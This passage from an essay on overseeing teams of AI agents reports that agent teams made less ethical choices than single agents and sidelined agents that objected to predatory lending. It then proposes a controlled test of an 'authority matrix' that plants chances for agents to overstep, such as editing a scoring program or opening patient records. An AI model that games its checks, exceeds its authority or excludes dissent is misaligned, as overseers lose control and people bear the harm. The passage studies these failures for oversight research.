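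These 90 versions come close to testing authority structures, but none was an authority matrix of the kind described here. In a hierarchy of agents that exchange emails, no software blocks a step until someone agrees. The agents that objected to predatory lending could be left out of the conversation because nobody needed their approval. If they had been approvers and a scheduler had enforced that role, their colleagues could not have proceeded without their approval. This is a reason to expect a matrix to work better than a hierarchy, though it is still a prediction.

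Changing the model made a larger difference. The table shows the team's score minus the single agent's:

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

With the newer model, the ethics gap almost disappeared in the consultancy and the sepsis task, and the team lost most of its business advantage. In the news task, the team and the single agent both behaved better, but the gap between them stayed the same. Among the other models, Sonnet 4 showed a large gap, while GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without a team. GPT-5-Mini did better alone because its agents often failed to write emails in the required format.

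All five models are now several generations old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current agents. Tests of a single agent did not predict how a team of the same agents would behave, and that finding still matters. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* reports a similar result from an informal experiment, in which a team of agents that kept closely to their job descriptions ended up with a false picture of the situation, while a single agent in the same scenario did not.

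There is better evidence that agents obey a written table, since the models in Siu and colleagues' test refused far more forbidden requests when given written permissions. But a group of agents can obey every limit and still do poor research, and added structure can make agents do worse, as one workflow did for Wen and colleagues' agents.

### An experiment that would settle it

A fair test would give the same research projects to agents under four arrangements:

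| Arrangement | What the agents work with |
|---|---|
| No matrix | Tools, a sandbox and a budget of GPU-hours |
| Written matrix | The same, with the matrix in their prompts |
| Enforced matrix | The same again, with software that checks limits and approvals |
| Random approvals | No matrix, but as many approval requests as under the enforced matrix, at randomly chosen actions |

The random approvals serve as a control, because any arrangement that makes people review agents' work more often might improve it. If random approvals work as well as the enforced matrix, the benefit comes from human attention, and choosing the matrix's rows and limits carefully is wasted effort.

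Charts are easier to test with agents than with people in one way, because a group can start the same project four times with identical copies of the agents, none of which remembers the other attempts. The researchers would remember earlier attempts, so a different one should supervise each attempt. Across projects, every researcher should supervise each arrangement equally often.

Afterwards, judges who don't know which arrangement each project used would check whether its conclusion holds on data that neither the agents nor the researchers had seen. The group would also plant opportunities for agents to exceed their authority, such as a scoring program that an agent could edit or a file of invented patient records that it has no reason to open. It would record the GPU-hours, researcher hours and days each project took. An enforced matrix might prevent overstepping but delay the work, so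 the group should decide before the experiment how much delay it would accept.

The number of projects depends on how large an effect the group wants to detect. Let d be the average difference in quality between two arrangements, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across projects. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, the group needs about:

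n = (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 7.84 ÷ d²

This comes to about 32 projects if d is 0.5, and about 125 if d is 0.25. The small runs in the hospital-report project used 2,400 GPU-hours. At that rate, running 32 projects four times each would take 307,200 GPU-hours, which is more than five months of the invented group's entire budget. The group's agents would probably switch to a new model before the end. Ten groups of the same size could together finish in about half a month, so the study is better suited to a central AI office or a large AI company.

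A company that has already decided to introduce a matrix could test it more easily by randomly choosing the order in which its groups adopt it, then comparing the groups that have it with those still waiting, as Schaubroeck and colleagues did with workers. This would also show whether staff keep the matrix up to date and whether the people who approve requests stay patient, which short projects can't show.

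Neither design would reveal much about rare accidents. If agents without a matrix destroyed an important dataset once in every 1,000 projects, there would be a 97% chance of seeing no such loss in 32 projects. To test whether the matrix prevents such accidents, the group would have to plant opportunities for them, which it can do hundreds of times with dummy data.
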